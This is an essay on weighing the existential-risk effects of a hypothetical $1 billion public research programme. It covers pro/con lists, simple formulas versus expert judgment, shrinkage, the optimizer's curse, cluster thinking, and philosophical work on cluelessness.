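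The equal speed-up is harmless here only because nothing else depends on the date. If diplomats needed until 2050 to agree on a treaty covering the weapon, its arrival in 2049 would leave a year without a treaty. By contrast, if all research permanently ran 10% faster from 2026, the gap itself would shrink to about nine years, but work on treaties and safety rules might not speed up.

The order in which two dangers arrive also matters. Bostrom thought it better for humanity to face superintelligent AI before advanced nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Superintelligence might remove the danger from nanotechnology, but developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the danger from superintelligence, which people would have to face in any case.

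Some protective technologies are hard to misuse. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gives two examples from work on pandemics. One is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and matches it against known organisms. It could detect a new disease in waste water from its exponential growth, before anyone has symptoms. The other is cleaning indoor air with better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Both work against unfamiliar pathogens, including engineered ones, and Ord judges that research on them systematically helps defence rather than attack.

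The mix of projects in the research budget therefore matters as well as the total. If the programme funded every field in proportion to what the world already spends, it would bring everything forward by about three hours without changing the order of arrival. To change the order, it has to favour some fields over others, so the official needs to know what the $1 billion will pay for.

### The list for the research budget

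Suppose the programme covers a broad range of science, including some work on biology and computing and a small share for safety. An official who follows the procedure might list six effects, four that would lower existential risk and two that would raise it.

| Variable | Causal sentence | Opposite channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Pro:** protective technology | The research brings forward vaccines and disease surveillance, which lowers risk because an engineered pandemic would kill fewer people. | People who feel protected may take more risks. |
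| **Pro:** greater wealth | The research makes the country richer, which lowers risk because rich countries spend more on safety. | More groups can afford dangerous equipment. |
| **Pro:** better institutions | The research gives governments better evidence and more trained staff, which lowers risk because they notice dangers sooner. | More capable governments can also run larger weapons programmes. |
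| **Pro:** more safety research | Some of the money pays people to study the dangers themselves, which lowers risk because engineers can fix a flaw before it does harm. | Studying a danger can create it. |
| **Con:** faster dangerous technology | The research brings forward methods for making pathogens and weapons, which raises risk because they may arrive before the defences. | Responsible people may get there first and build in safeguards. |
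| **Con:** sharper rivalry | Other countries see the programme as a bid for advantage and speed up their own, which raises risk because people in a race cut corners on safety. | Rivalry can also push governments to develop defences. |

Some of the opposite channels are significant. Gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or more infectious to learn how natural ones might evolve, is a kind of safety research. Ord considers it one of the most worrying sources of an extreme pandemic, and thinks pathogens have escaped from laboratories much more often than people realise. If a large part of the programme's safety money went to this research, the fourth entry might belong under Con.

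Having four pros and only two cons doesn't show that the pros outweigh the cons, because the count depends on how the entries are divided. Listing vaccines and disease surveillance separately, for example, would make five pros. The entries have to be weighed, but the list must first be corrected for some common mistakes.

### Common mistakes and how to check for them

The easiest mistake is to count one channel twice. Greater wealth lowers risk partly because a rich country buys more vaccines, and the official may already have counted those vaccines under protective technology. To check for this, she can suppose that one entry has already had its full effect and ask how much another would add. Suppose disease surveillance alone would halve the risk from a pandemic, and better vaccines alone would also halve it. If they work independently, the second halves only the risk that the first has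 left, so a quarter of the original risk remains. Adding the two reductions would wrongly imply that no risk remains. If the second entry would add nothing, both entries describe the same channel.

A list can also be one-sided without its author noticing, especially if she wrote it in one sitting. It helps to add to the list over three or four days, as Franklin did, and to look for opposite channels. She can also list the effects of the reverse decision. If the government were cutting $1 billion from research instead of adding it, someone might object that good scientists would move to a hostile country, or welcome the extra time for regulators to catch up. Both points apply to the original decision with the sign reversed, so the original list is incomplete if it omits either.

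Sometimes the list is reasonably complete but its conclusion suits the author too well. Suppose a ministry chose this programme for its $5 billion in direct benefits, then learned about existential risk and concluded that the same programme was also the best available way to reduce it. People who compare charities call this suspicious convergence. If there were 100 possible programmes and the two goals were unrelated, the best programme for one would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the best for the other. The goals are probably related, which raises that chance, but the best programme for each will still usually be different, just as the tallest player in a sports league is seldom the heaviest even though height and weight are correlated.

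The concept of risk factors makes this mistake easier, as Ord warned in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Education may well be a security factor, so anyone who already wanted to work on education can say they are reducing existential risk. But almost everything affects a factor that broad, and one more person's contribution to it is very small. Ord fears that people will return to the popular causes they already liked instead of doing neglected work on particular dangers.

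A convenient conclusion can still be true, and a modest one is less suspicious than a strong one. A slight reduction in existential risk from a good research programme would not be very surprising. The ministry can test the stronger claim by comparing its programme with one designed to reduce existential risk, such as Shulman and Thornley's package. It can also ask someone with nothing to gain from the decision to write a separate list before seeing the ministry's. If learning about existential risk has changed the ministry's reasons but none of its plans, it should reconsider its conclusion.

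Finally, the list may lack an entry that would reverse the conclusion. Bostrom calls such an entry a crucial consideration, meaning an idea or fact that would overturn people's conclusion about where to direct their efforts, not just adjust it, if they took it into account. His example is a hiker who is working out the best route with a map and compass and then discovers that the compass needle has come loose.

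Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with a chain of arguments about whether to fund nanotechnology, some of which come from the engineer Eric Drexler. The technology could bring better medicine and clean energy, so people should fund it. But terrorists or armies could use it to build terrible weapons, so they shouldn't. Somebody will develop it anyway, and it would be better if responsible people did so first, so they should. But the responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would only leave less time to prepare, so they shouldn't. Yet nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier has further to go and takes longer, leaving more time to prepare, so they should fund it at once. But superintelligence might arrive first and remove the danger, so it is better to oppose extra funding. Then again, opposing it would antagonise the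 scientists whose help is needed to make the technology safer, so it is better not to oppose it. The advice has reversed six times, and Bostrom sees no clear reason to think the arguments stop there.

Some philosophers take reversals like these as grounds for suspending judgement. The reversals can also help an official find what is missing from a list, because most of them can be found by asking a few questions that apply to almost any action. Would somebody else do it anyway? Does it change the order in which things arrive? Will it make people prepare for the danger earlier or later? How will others react? For the research budget, the question about preparation adds an entry missing from the table. If the programme made a dangerous technology visible ten years before it was usable, governments might start preparing much earlier than they otherwise would, and faster progress on that technology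 might then lower existential risk.

No check can prove that a list is complete, but the official can write beside each entry the fact that would reverse its sign, such as "the safety money goes to gain-of-function research" or "defences arrive only after a visible threat". She can check the first in the programme's budget and the second by studying how governments responded to earlier threats. Bostrom also suggests changing one's estimates less than a powerful new argument seems to require, since another argument may soon support the opposite conclusion.

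## Weighing the list: counts, rough sizes and the largest item

The official can combine the four pros and two cons on her list in three obvious ways. She can count the entries on each side. She can give each entry a rough size and add up the sizes. Or she can read through the list and form an overall judgment, as most people do. Psychologists have compared these methods on problems where the right answer later became known.

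### Experts against simple formulas

In the mid-1960s, a committee at the University of Oregon chose graduate students in psychology by rating the applicants. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared these ratings with the ones that teaching staff gave the same students a few years later. The correlation was only 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, though the comparison covered just 23 students. Dawes then tried a formula that combined a student's test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. With weights from regression, which finds the best fit to past cases, the formula's correlation with the staff ratings was 0.38 on new cases. With the three measures put on a common scale and weighted equally, the correlation was 0.48.

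Dawes reports five such comparisons:

| What people had to predict | People's own judgment | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
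| The value of an ellipse under an artificial formula | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

Equal weights beat people's own judgment in every comparison, and beat regression in three of the four comparisons that include it. The psychiatric study was the largest. In it, 29 clinical psychologists judged 861 patients from 11 personality test scores, and only five of the psychologists did better than equal weights.

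Dawes thinks this happens because people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded various features, and then rated each case's overall severity. These ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the coded features predicted survival when a regression combined them.

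Equal weights work well because moderate errors in the weights make little difference. If X and Y are unrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80, even though their weights are reversed. Getting the sign of a weight wrong is much worse, because X + 2Y and X − 2Y correlate at −0.6.

Counting is even simpler than equal weighting, because it reduces every item to a yes or a no. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it in 1999 on 20 data sets from fields such as biology, economics and sociology. According to *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010), the task was to say which of two things ranked higher on some measure, such as which of two cities had more homelessness. Czerlinski and colleagues fitted each method to half of a data set, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times. Counting was right 69% of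 the time, about as often as regression when it too had only yes-or-no information (68%). When regression had the full numbers, it was right 76% of the time.

A single good item can sometimes predict as well as a whole list. A rule called take-the-best, which checks the items one at a time from the most reliable down and decides by the first one that separates the two options, also reached 76% with the full numbers. In a study of 60 firms that Dawes cites, the ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly predicted whether a firm would go bankrupt in 80% of cases, while loan officers averaged 74%.

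### How far the evidence transfers

In all of these studies, the researchers could check the predictions against an outcome, but nobody can do this for the official's list. For outcomes that can't be measured, such as whether an applicant will have a fulfilling career, Dawes suggested that a university could still add up the things it expects to help. Critics objected that the results might be different for important outcomes in the distant future. Dawes replied that such outcomes are harder to predict by any method, and that nobody had given a reason why intuition should predict them better than a formula. This is a fair reply, but it relies on a lack of evidence for intuition rather than on any test of long-range predictions.

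The studies also used items whose direction people already knew. Better grades point to a better student whatever the test score is, whereas greater wealth might lower existential risk in one situation and raise it in another. This difference is serious because Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that accuracy depended much more on getting the directions right than on ranking the items correctly by reliability.

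Items must also be on a common scale before they can be weighted equally. Dawes warns that it would be nonsense to add test scores to grades without first adjusting for how much each varies between students. The official has no set of past programmes to base that adjustment on, and one of her entries may be thirty times as important as another.

Finally, most of these tasks involved ranking, such as judging which student is better or which city has more homelessness. The official has to compare a total with zero and with the break-even change. She can't use a count of four to two to judge whether the programme changes existential risk by more or less than 4 in 10 million, because the count has no units.

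The evidence therefore gives some support for adding the entries up instead of relying on an overall impression, but little for counting them. An overall impression can still serve as a check. If the official writes hers down before doing the sum, and the two disagree, she may have left something off the list.

### Scoring the research budget

Suppose the official scores each entry in units of 1 in 100 million, using the steps 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. Each step is about three times the one before, which is as much precision as she can justify. A plus means existential risk falls, and a minus means it rises. On this scale, the break-even change for people now alive is 40.

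The scores below are invented, but they fit the earlier figures. The two cons add up to 33, which is the upper bound for a typical programme. If existential risk rises with the chance of a great-power war as Ord guesses, the −3 for rivalry means the programme raises the chance of such a war by about 2 in a million.

| Entry | Score | Total if this entry is one step smaller | Total if it is one step larger |
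|---|---|---|---|
| Protective technology | +10 | −25 | +2 |
| Greater wealth | +3 | −20 | −11 |
| Better institutions | +1 | −19 | −16 |
| More safety research | +1 | −19 | −16 |
| Faster dangerous technology | −30 | +2 | −88 |
| Sharper rivalry | −3 | −16 | −25 |

The list has four pros and two cons, so a simple count favours the programme. But the scores add up to 15 − 33 = −18, so on these figures the programme raises existential risk by 18 in 100 million. Without the largest con, the total would be +12.

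If the official counts only people now alive, she should still fund the programme, because 18 is less than the break-even change of 40. The added risk has an expected cost of $1.8 billion, which leaves $2.2 billion of the $4 billion net benefit. If the stake is a thousand times larger, the break-even change falls to 0.04 and the expected cost rises to $1.8 trillion, so she should reject the programme.

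The official should spend most of her remaining time on dangerous technology. If its entry in the table is one step larger, the total is −88, which is well past the break-even change even for people now alive. No other entry can do this with an error of one step. For example, the total would barely change if safety research were three times as important as she thought. She could find out which projects involve pathogens or weapons, whether private firms would do the same work anyway, and how much sooner the results would arrive.

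This advice has two limits. First, the official may be unable to learn anything more about a very large entry. She would then do better to study protective technology, which can also change the sign of the total. Second, which entry is largest depends partly on how she divides the list. If she split dangerous technology into pathogens, weapons and computing at −10 each, the sum would still be −18, but none of the three would stand out from protective technology.

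### Shrinking a rough estimate

The −18 comes from six guesses, so it would be a mistake to treat it like a measurement. A common remedy is shrinkage, which pulls a rough estimate toward what one would have expected before making it. That earlier expectation is called a prior. The rougher the estimate, the further it moves:

shrunk estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean,

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true effects)²).

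Both spreads are standard deviations. For a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

Suppose the official thinks that programmes of this size are as likely to lower existential risk as to raise it, and that their effects have a standard deviation of 10. The upper bound of 33 is then more than three standard deviations from zero. If her estimates have a typical error of 30, then α = 1 ÷ (1 + 3²) = 0.1, and her estimate of −18 shrinks to −1.8.

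Shrinkage makes the direct effect matter relatively more. If only people now alive count, the added risk costs $180 million instead of $1.8 billion. But the programme still fails at the larger stake, where the shrunken estimate of −1.8 is 45 times the break-even change and costs $180 billion. The direct effect would decide the matter there only if the official believed that the true effects of such programmes have a standard deviation of less than about 1.4.

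Shrinking an estimate toward zero never changes its sign, because α is always positive. A prior centred elsewhere can change the sign. Someone who believes that public research usually lowers existential risk by 5 units would turn −18 into 0.1 × (−18) + 0.9 × 5 = +2.7. Any prior mean above +2 also makes the result positive, so with an estimate this rough, the sign depends mostly on the prior.

The sign of the total can also change if the official shrinks each entry toward zero separately, because some entries are rougher than others. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 10 for every entry, and her errors have standard deviations of 30 for dangerous technology, 10 for protective technology and 3 for the rest. Dangerous technology then shrinks from −30 to −3 and protective technology from +10 to +5, and the total becomes about +4. But programmes may differ much more in how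 far they speed up dangerous technology than in their other effects. If the standard deviation of the true effects for that entry is 30, it shrinks only to −15 and the total is about −8. The official has no data to show which standard deviation is right.

### The optimizer's curse

Shrinkage matters most when someone chooses the option with the highest estimate from several. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that this option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high.

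If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. If the true values are instead one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

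The curse also makes uncertain options look better than well-understood ones. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a choice between 30 charitable programmes whose true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The estimates were typically off by 50 lives for the 15 "grounded" programmes and by 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. A donor who ignored the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the programme with the highest estimate.

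Smith and Winkler's remedy is the shrinkage formula above, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In titotal's simulation, the formula multiplies grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative programme needs four times the estimated effect to rank equal to a grounded one. The donor chose correctly between the best grounded and the best speculative programme about 75% of the time with the formula, compared with about 30% without it.

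As titotal points out, nobody knows the true spreads in practice. People see only their own estimates, which mix real differences with errors. Errors can also be shared across estimates. For example, an official who is too gloomy about technology in general will be too gloomy about every research programme. Such errors weaken the curse, so a correction that ignores them goes too far. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, makes no general correction for the curse, but it multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from follow-ups to one experiment.

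For the research budget, the curse first affects the estimated benefit of $5 billion. If the ministry picked this programme from many because its estimated benefit was the highest, that estimate is probably too high. A correction factor of 0.8 would cut it to $4 billion and the net benefit to $3 billion. The break-even change would fall from 40 to 30, which is still more than 18.

The curse would be much worse if the ministry chose programmes for their effect on existential risk. Suppose it compared 30 programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 10 units, using estimates whose independent errors had a standard deviation of 30. The programme with the best estimate would appear to lower existential risk by about 65 units, but its true effect would average about 6.5.

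The curse also applies within the official's list. The estimate for dangerous technology is the largest of six rough guesses, so it is more likely than the others to be too high. She should expect closer study to lower it on average, though it might still turn out to be larger.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Some people think that besides discounting a very uncertain argument, we should limit how much it can affect a decision. Holden Karnofsky defended this view in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the decision, makes a best guess at each step, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several perspectives, reaches a conclusion from each, and gives more weight to the perspectives that seem less likely to change with further study.

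Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that funds research into space colonisation. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then reduces both estimates to account for various doubts, multiplying the vaccination estimate by 1/4 and the space estimate by 1/8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's, as it easily could be if the future is very large. The cluster thinker treats the space calculation as one weak argument for that charity. The vaccination charity is a better organisation, has more support from experts and belongs to a category of charities with a better record, so the cluster thinker chooses it.

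A cluster thinker caps the weight of shaky arguments, so a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

Karnofsky's main reason is that a single missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long calculation. One argument for cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later) depends on ten propositions, each given a probability of 50% to 80%. If the probability of one is really 1 in 100,000, the final probability is at least 50,000 times too high. He also thinks people should allow for their own poor judgment. Someone who is drunk and thinks of an excellent reason to jump from a height should distrust the reasoning, however large the benefit appears. He still values sequence thinking for producing new ideas and making assumptions visible, and believes the world needs more of it.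 He would use cluster thinking mainly for the final choice.

In the companion piece *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) tries to derive something like the cap from probability theory. He treats each perspective as a model that gives an estimate with some uncertainty, and combines them so that more uncertain models count for less. In the simplest case, each model's weight is proportional to 1 ÷ (its standard deviation)². This is the shrinkage formula again, with the prior as one of the models.

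The formula can produce a cap, but only if more extreme claims are also more uncertain. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 10, an estimate of −18 with an error of 30 becomes −1.8. If the estimate and the error are both ten times larger, the result is only −0.2, so the more extreme claim has less influence. But if the estimate rises to −180 and the error stays at 30, the result is −18, and there is no cap. Karnofsky's worked example also uses medians, because the distributions he chose have such long tails that their means were unrealistically high. Expected value is a mean, and he believes the same points hold for means but doesn't show it.

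Karnofsky also claims that cluster thinking resembles how successful forecasters combine several models without letting any one dominate. In the EA Forum discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you*, one commenter objected that this evidence is about averaging predictions, whereas cluster thinking averages decisions. Forecasters are scored on how accurately they predict what will happen. If someone combines predictions as they do and then maximises expected value, the most extreme model can still dominate the result.

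The two kinds of averaging can give different results, as the research budget example shows. Suppose the official has three equally credible models of the programme. The first is her list as it stands. The second leaves out dangerous technology because somebody else would develop it just as soon. In the third, all the effects cancel.

| Model | Change in units | Net value, stake of $10^16 | Net value, stake of $10^19 |
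|---|---|---|---|
| The full list | −18 | +$2.2 billion | −$1.8 trillion |
| Without dangerous technology | +12 | +$5.2 billion | +$1.2 trillion |
| Everything cancels | 0 | +$4 billion | +$4 billion |
| Average of the three predictions | −2 | +$3.8 billion | −$196 billion |

With the smaller stake, the programme yields a net gain under all three models and under their average. With the larger stake, it yields a net gain under two of the three, so the official would fund it if she averaged the decisions. She would reject it if she averaged the predictions, because the average prediction is −2 and the expected loss is $196 billion. Averaging the decisions has the same weakness as counting pros and cons, since it gives a gain of $4 billion as much weight as a loss of $1.8 trillion.

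The objection is right that the forecasting record doesn't support taking a vote. Karnofsky's other reasons, which are about the danger of trusting a long calculation, still have some force here. The average of −2 is fragile, because if the second model gave +20 instead of +12, the average would be positive and the official would fund the programme at either stake.

Capping the entries in the list raises a different problem, because the official would have no evidence about where to set the cap. If no entry can count for more than 10, the total for the research budget is +2, but with any cap above 12 the total is negative. A cap of 10 would also treat a programme with a real danger of −1,000 the same as this one.

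## Estimating an effect whose direction is uncertain

The official's total can come out positive or negative depending on how she shrinks or caps a few rough guesses, so she can't simply declare that the research raises existential risk. But she can say how probable she thinks it is. Suppose the net effect has size *m*. With probability *p* it raises existential risk by *m*, and otherwise it lowers existential risk by the same amount. Then

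expected harm = *p* × *m* − (1 − *p*) × *m* = (2*p* − 1) × *m*.

If she thinks harm is 60% likely and sets *m* at the upper bound of 3.3 in 10 million, the expected harm is a fifth of *m*, or about 0.67 in 10 million. This costs $0.67 billion if the stake is $10^16 and $670 billion if it is $10^19. The research has a net direct benefit of $4 billion, so she should fund it at the smaller stake and reject it at the larger one.

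Doubt about the sign makes the expected effect smaller, but cancels it only if *p* is exactly 0.5. The table includes the stake of $10^17 that follows from Thorstad's argument if technology always stays equally dangerous.

| Probability of harm | Share of *m* that remains | Expected cost, stake of $10^16 | Expected cost, stake of $10^17 | Expected cost, stake of $10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
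| 0.501 | 0.2% | $6.7 million | $67 million | $6.7 billion |
| 0.55 | 10% | $0.33 billion | $3.3 billion | $330 billion |
| 0.6 | 20% | $0.67 billion | $6.7 billion | $670 billion |
| 0.9 | 80% | $2.7 billion | $27 billion | $2.7 trillion |

With a stake of $10^16, no value of *p* reverses the decision, because even certain harm would cost only $3.3 billion. The official should reject the research if *p* is above 0.56 with a stake of $10^17, or above 0.5006 with a stake of $10^19.

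Her own scores also imply a figure of roughly 0.6. When she shrank her estimate from −18 to −1.8, the remaining uncertainty had a standard deviation of about 9.5, which gives a 58% chance that the research raises existential risk. The expected harm is then only 1.8 in 100 million, because under her prior most effects are much smaller than the upper bound. Multiplying −18 by 2*p* − 1 as well would discount the estimate twice, because the −18 already sets the good effects against the bad ones.

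The formula assumes that the harm and the benefit would be equally large. If the harm would be *h* and the benefit *b*, the expected harm is *p* × *h* − (1 − *p*) × *b*. Suppose the research has a 30% chance of raising existential risk by 30 in 100 million and a 70% chance of lowering it by 10 in 100 million. The research will probably lower existential risk, but its expected effect is to raise it by 2 in 100 million.

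### Lenman's argument from unforeseeable effects

An official who can't foresee what research will lead to in a century might simply set *p* at 0.5. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this kind of ignorance creates a much more serious problem for consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes Lenman's example of a bandit called Richard, who raids a village in what is now southern Germany about a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. He kills everyone except a pregnant woman called Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so the deaths of Hitler's victims are among the consequences of Richard sparing her.

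Angie is not unusual. Hitler's family tree has around 2^100 places for people of her generation, far more than the number of people then alive, so most people of that time who have any 20th-century descendants are among his ancestors. Trivial acts can also change who exists. *The Cluelessness Objection* points out that even choosing whether to drive on a given day has this kind of effect, because it advances or delays other people's journeys, and a delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives.

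MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Acts that change who will exist have massive consequences that nobody can foresee.
2. Many of the most important acts, and a great many trivial ones, change who will exist.
3. The foreseeable consequences of these acts are therefore a tiny part of their actual consequences.
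4. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, people can hardly ever tell whether such an act is right.
5. Starting the Holocaust changed who would exist on an enormous scale, so a consequentialist could hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly.
6. Everyone can tell that he did, so consequentialism is false.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves accepts that the unforeseeable effects of an act are probably larger than the foreseeable ones. She rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that we can ignore the unforeseeable effects because they fade with time. A delay of a few seconds can change which child is conceived. That child will do a lifetime of things that another child would not have done, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

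The mathematics of random walks contradicts the view that the good and bad effects will cancel almost exactly. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average, and the chance that it is exactly zero is below 1%. The average distance grows in proportion to the square root of the number of effects. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

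Shiller thinks effects may fade if history contains many genuinely random events. Someone who puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change the probability of drawing any card afterwards. Similarly, if the generations between Richard and Hitler shuffled the possible histories of the 20th century, sparing Angie may hardly have changed the chance that someone like Hitler would appear. This is a good reason to disregard accidental effects, but it doesn't apply to lasting changes in the odds. Publishing a method for making a pathogen is more like removing a card from the deck, because the card is still missing after the shuffle.

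### When unforeseeable effects cancel

Greaves replies to Lenman by considering expected consequences instead of actual ones. Nobody knows whether helping an old woman across the road will lead to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her will. If the two possibilities are equally probable, they cancel out, and the foreseeable effects determine whether helping or not helping has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this situation simple cluelessness.

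Her reply relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman and many other philosophers reject this principle because its results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose a person knows only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that each cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are ten colours including red.

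The official would have the same difficulty. If she considers only "raises existential risk" and "lowers existential risk", *p* is 1/2. If she treats the six entries on her list as equally likely to determine the sign, two of the six are cons and *p* is 1/3. If she splits dangerous technology into pathogens, weapons and computing, four of the eight entries are cons and *p* is 1/2 again. At the larger stake, the difference between 1/3 and 1/2 is worth $1.1 trillion, which is far too much to depend on how she divides the entries.

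Greaves answers that these puzzles show only that the principle fails without restrictions. People sensibly give heads a probability of 1/2 when they know nothing about a coin. Medical researchers commonly interpret a trial starting from a "flat" prior, which also relies on some form of indifference. Greaves admits that nobody has worked out exactly which restrictions are needed. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Elinor Mason argues that people can't defend the principle independently but need it for practical reasoning, so giving it up would mean giving up rationality as a whole, not just consequentialism.

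Lenman's argument is also much weaker once he grants the principle, as the MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out. A human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives may also be at stake, so people have no reason to give less weight to the effects they know about.

Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where people have specific reasons to expect one option's unforeseeable effects to be substantially better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other.

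Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Charity evaluators have good evidence about how many young children the nets save, and the standard calculation counts only the deaths prevented. But saving children also affects population size, because the children may later have children themselves and parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign funding may also make citizens less likely to demand health care from their own government. These arguments have no matching opposites, so the official can't cancel them as she could the stories about the dictator. Greaves sees no plausible principle that requires equal probabilities whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

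*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes. Greaves is unsure how much complex cluelessness should trouble anyone. A government deciding whether to go to war faces it, and so does a person deciding whether to have children or which degree to take. Most people in these situations make a sensible judgement and accept that it is partly arbitrary.

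### Testing the research budget for symmetry

The official can test each channel by exchanging the options in its causal sentence and asking whether the new sentence is exactly as plausible.

Funding the research could delay a commuter, so that a different child is born and grows up to start a war. Not funding it could delay a commuter just as easily, and the funder has no evidence about which delay would be worse, so she can leave this effect out of her estimate.

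"Funding the research brings forward methods for making pathogens" fails the test, because exchanging the options gives "Not funding the research brings forward methods for making pathogens", which is possible but much less likely. So she has to estimate this channel. The same is true of all six entries on her list, because she wrote each one down for a specific reason.

If the entries roughly balance, that is good enough at the smaller stake, since she should fund the research in any case. At a stake of $10^19, *p* has to be no higher than 0.5006, and rough balance can't establish that. Two arguments that seem about equally strong could easily justify 0.48 or 0.52. The expected effect is a loss of $133 billion at 0.52 and a gain of the same amount at 0.48.

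### Best guesses and fragile credences

An official who can't assume that *p* is 0.5 can still make a best guess and use it to maximise expected value. Greaves allows that this response may be correct, though she also explores replacing the single number with a set of probabilities. Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends using a single number. He agrees that "I just assign numbers to everything" is too glib, and thinks the official must also consider how easily further thought would change her number.

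A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It is resilient if further evidence or thought would hardly change it, and fragile if they would easily change it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and another has never been tossed and could have any bias with equal probability. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, that probability stays at almost exactly 50% for the first coin but rises to 11/12, or about 92%, for the second.

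Lewis uses this difference to explain why only some cluelessness calls for more work. Nobody will ever find out which hand movements prevent hurricanes, so a 50% credence about the effect of a hand movement is resilient, and people can ignore that effect. By contrast, his belief that economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future is fragile. He expects that an hour, a week or a decade of thought would change his best guess, although he would still be very uncertain afterwards.

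On this view, a donor who thinks about population growth for a few minutes and decides that the effects of bednets probably balance out makes a mistake if she stops there, when so much depends on the question and more thought could improve her answer. Choosing a number is not itself a mistake, and she should act on it if she could think only for those few minutes or if a thousand years of study would have led her to the same number. Lewis believes that people who try to do the most good have often stopped too early, working hard on easy questions such as how many children a charity saves and guessing at more important ones.

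Suppose the official reaches a *p* of 0.6 in an afternoon, and expects that a month of study would move it to either 0.4 or 0.8, with both equally likely. The two possible results have to average 0.6, because if she expected the study to raise her estimate overall, she should raise it now. At a stake of $10^16, the fragility of her estimate doesn't matter, since she should fund the research even at 0.8. At $10^19, her decision depends on the study's result, because she should fund the research at 0.4 and reject it at 0.8.

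Further study may also fail to settle the direction of the effect. If every argument turned out to be reversed by a further one, as in Bostrom's nanotechnology example, Lewis would be roughly indifferent about the long-term effects, just as he is about hurricanes. This is hard to justify when the stakes are largest, because being roughly indifferent doesn't mean that *p* is exactly 0.5, and an endless series of different arguments isn't the same as a pair of matching stories.

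### The objection that the number is arbitrary

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls using precise best guesses the "Naïve Response". In a passage Lewis quotes, Mogensen says this approach seems to "radically understate the depth of our uncertainty" about things like the indirect effects of bednets. The evidence is too ambiguous to support one exact probability over nearby ones.

The objection matters in practice for the research budget. Suppose two equally careful officials study the same list. One arrives at a *p* of 0.45 and the other at 0.6, and neither can point to evidence that the other overlooked. At a stake of $10^19, the research has an expected gain of about $330 billion by the first official's estimate and an expected loss of about $670 billion by the second's.

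Lewis replies that people usually have at least a vague sense of which numbers are more reasonable, and should combine the possibilities accordingly. If the two officials average their estimates, they get 0.525 and should reject the research. But if a third official adds an estimate of 0.4, the average falls to 0.483 and they should fund it. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one person, but at this stake the choice of panel can still determine whether the research should be funded.

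His stronger reply is that choosing between two options requires only a balance of probabilities. Someone who must decide immediately where to send money shouldn't toss a coin if she has even a slight reason to prefer one charity, because a guess that is slightly better than chance will do better on average.

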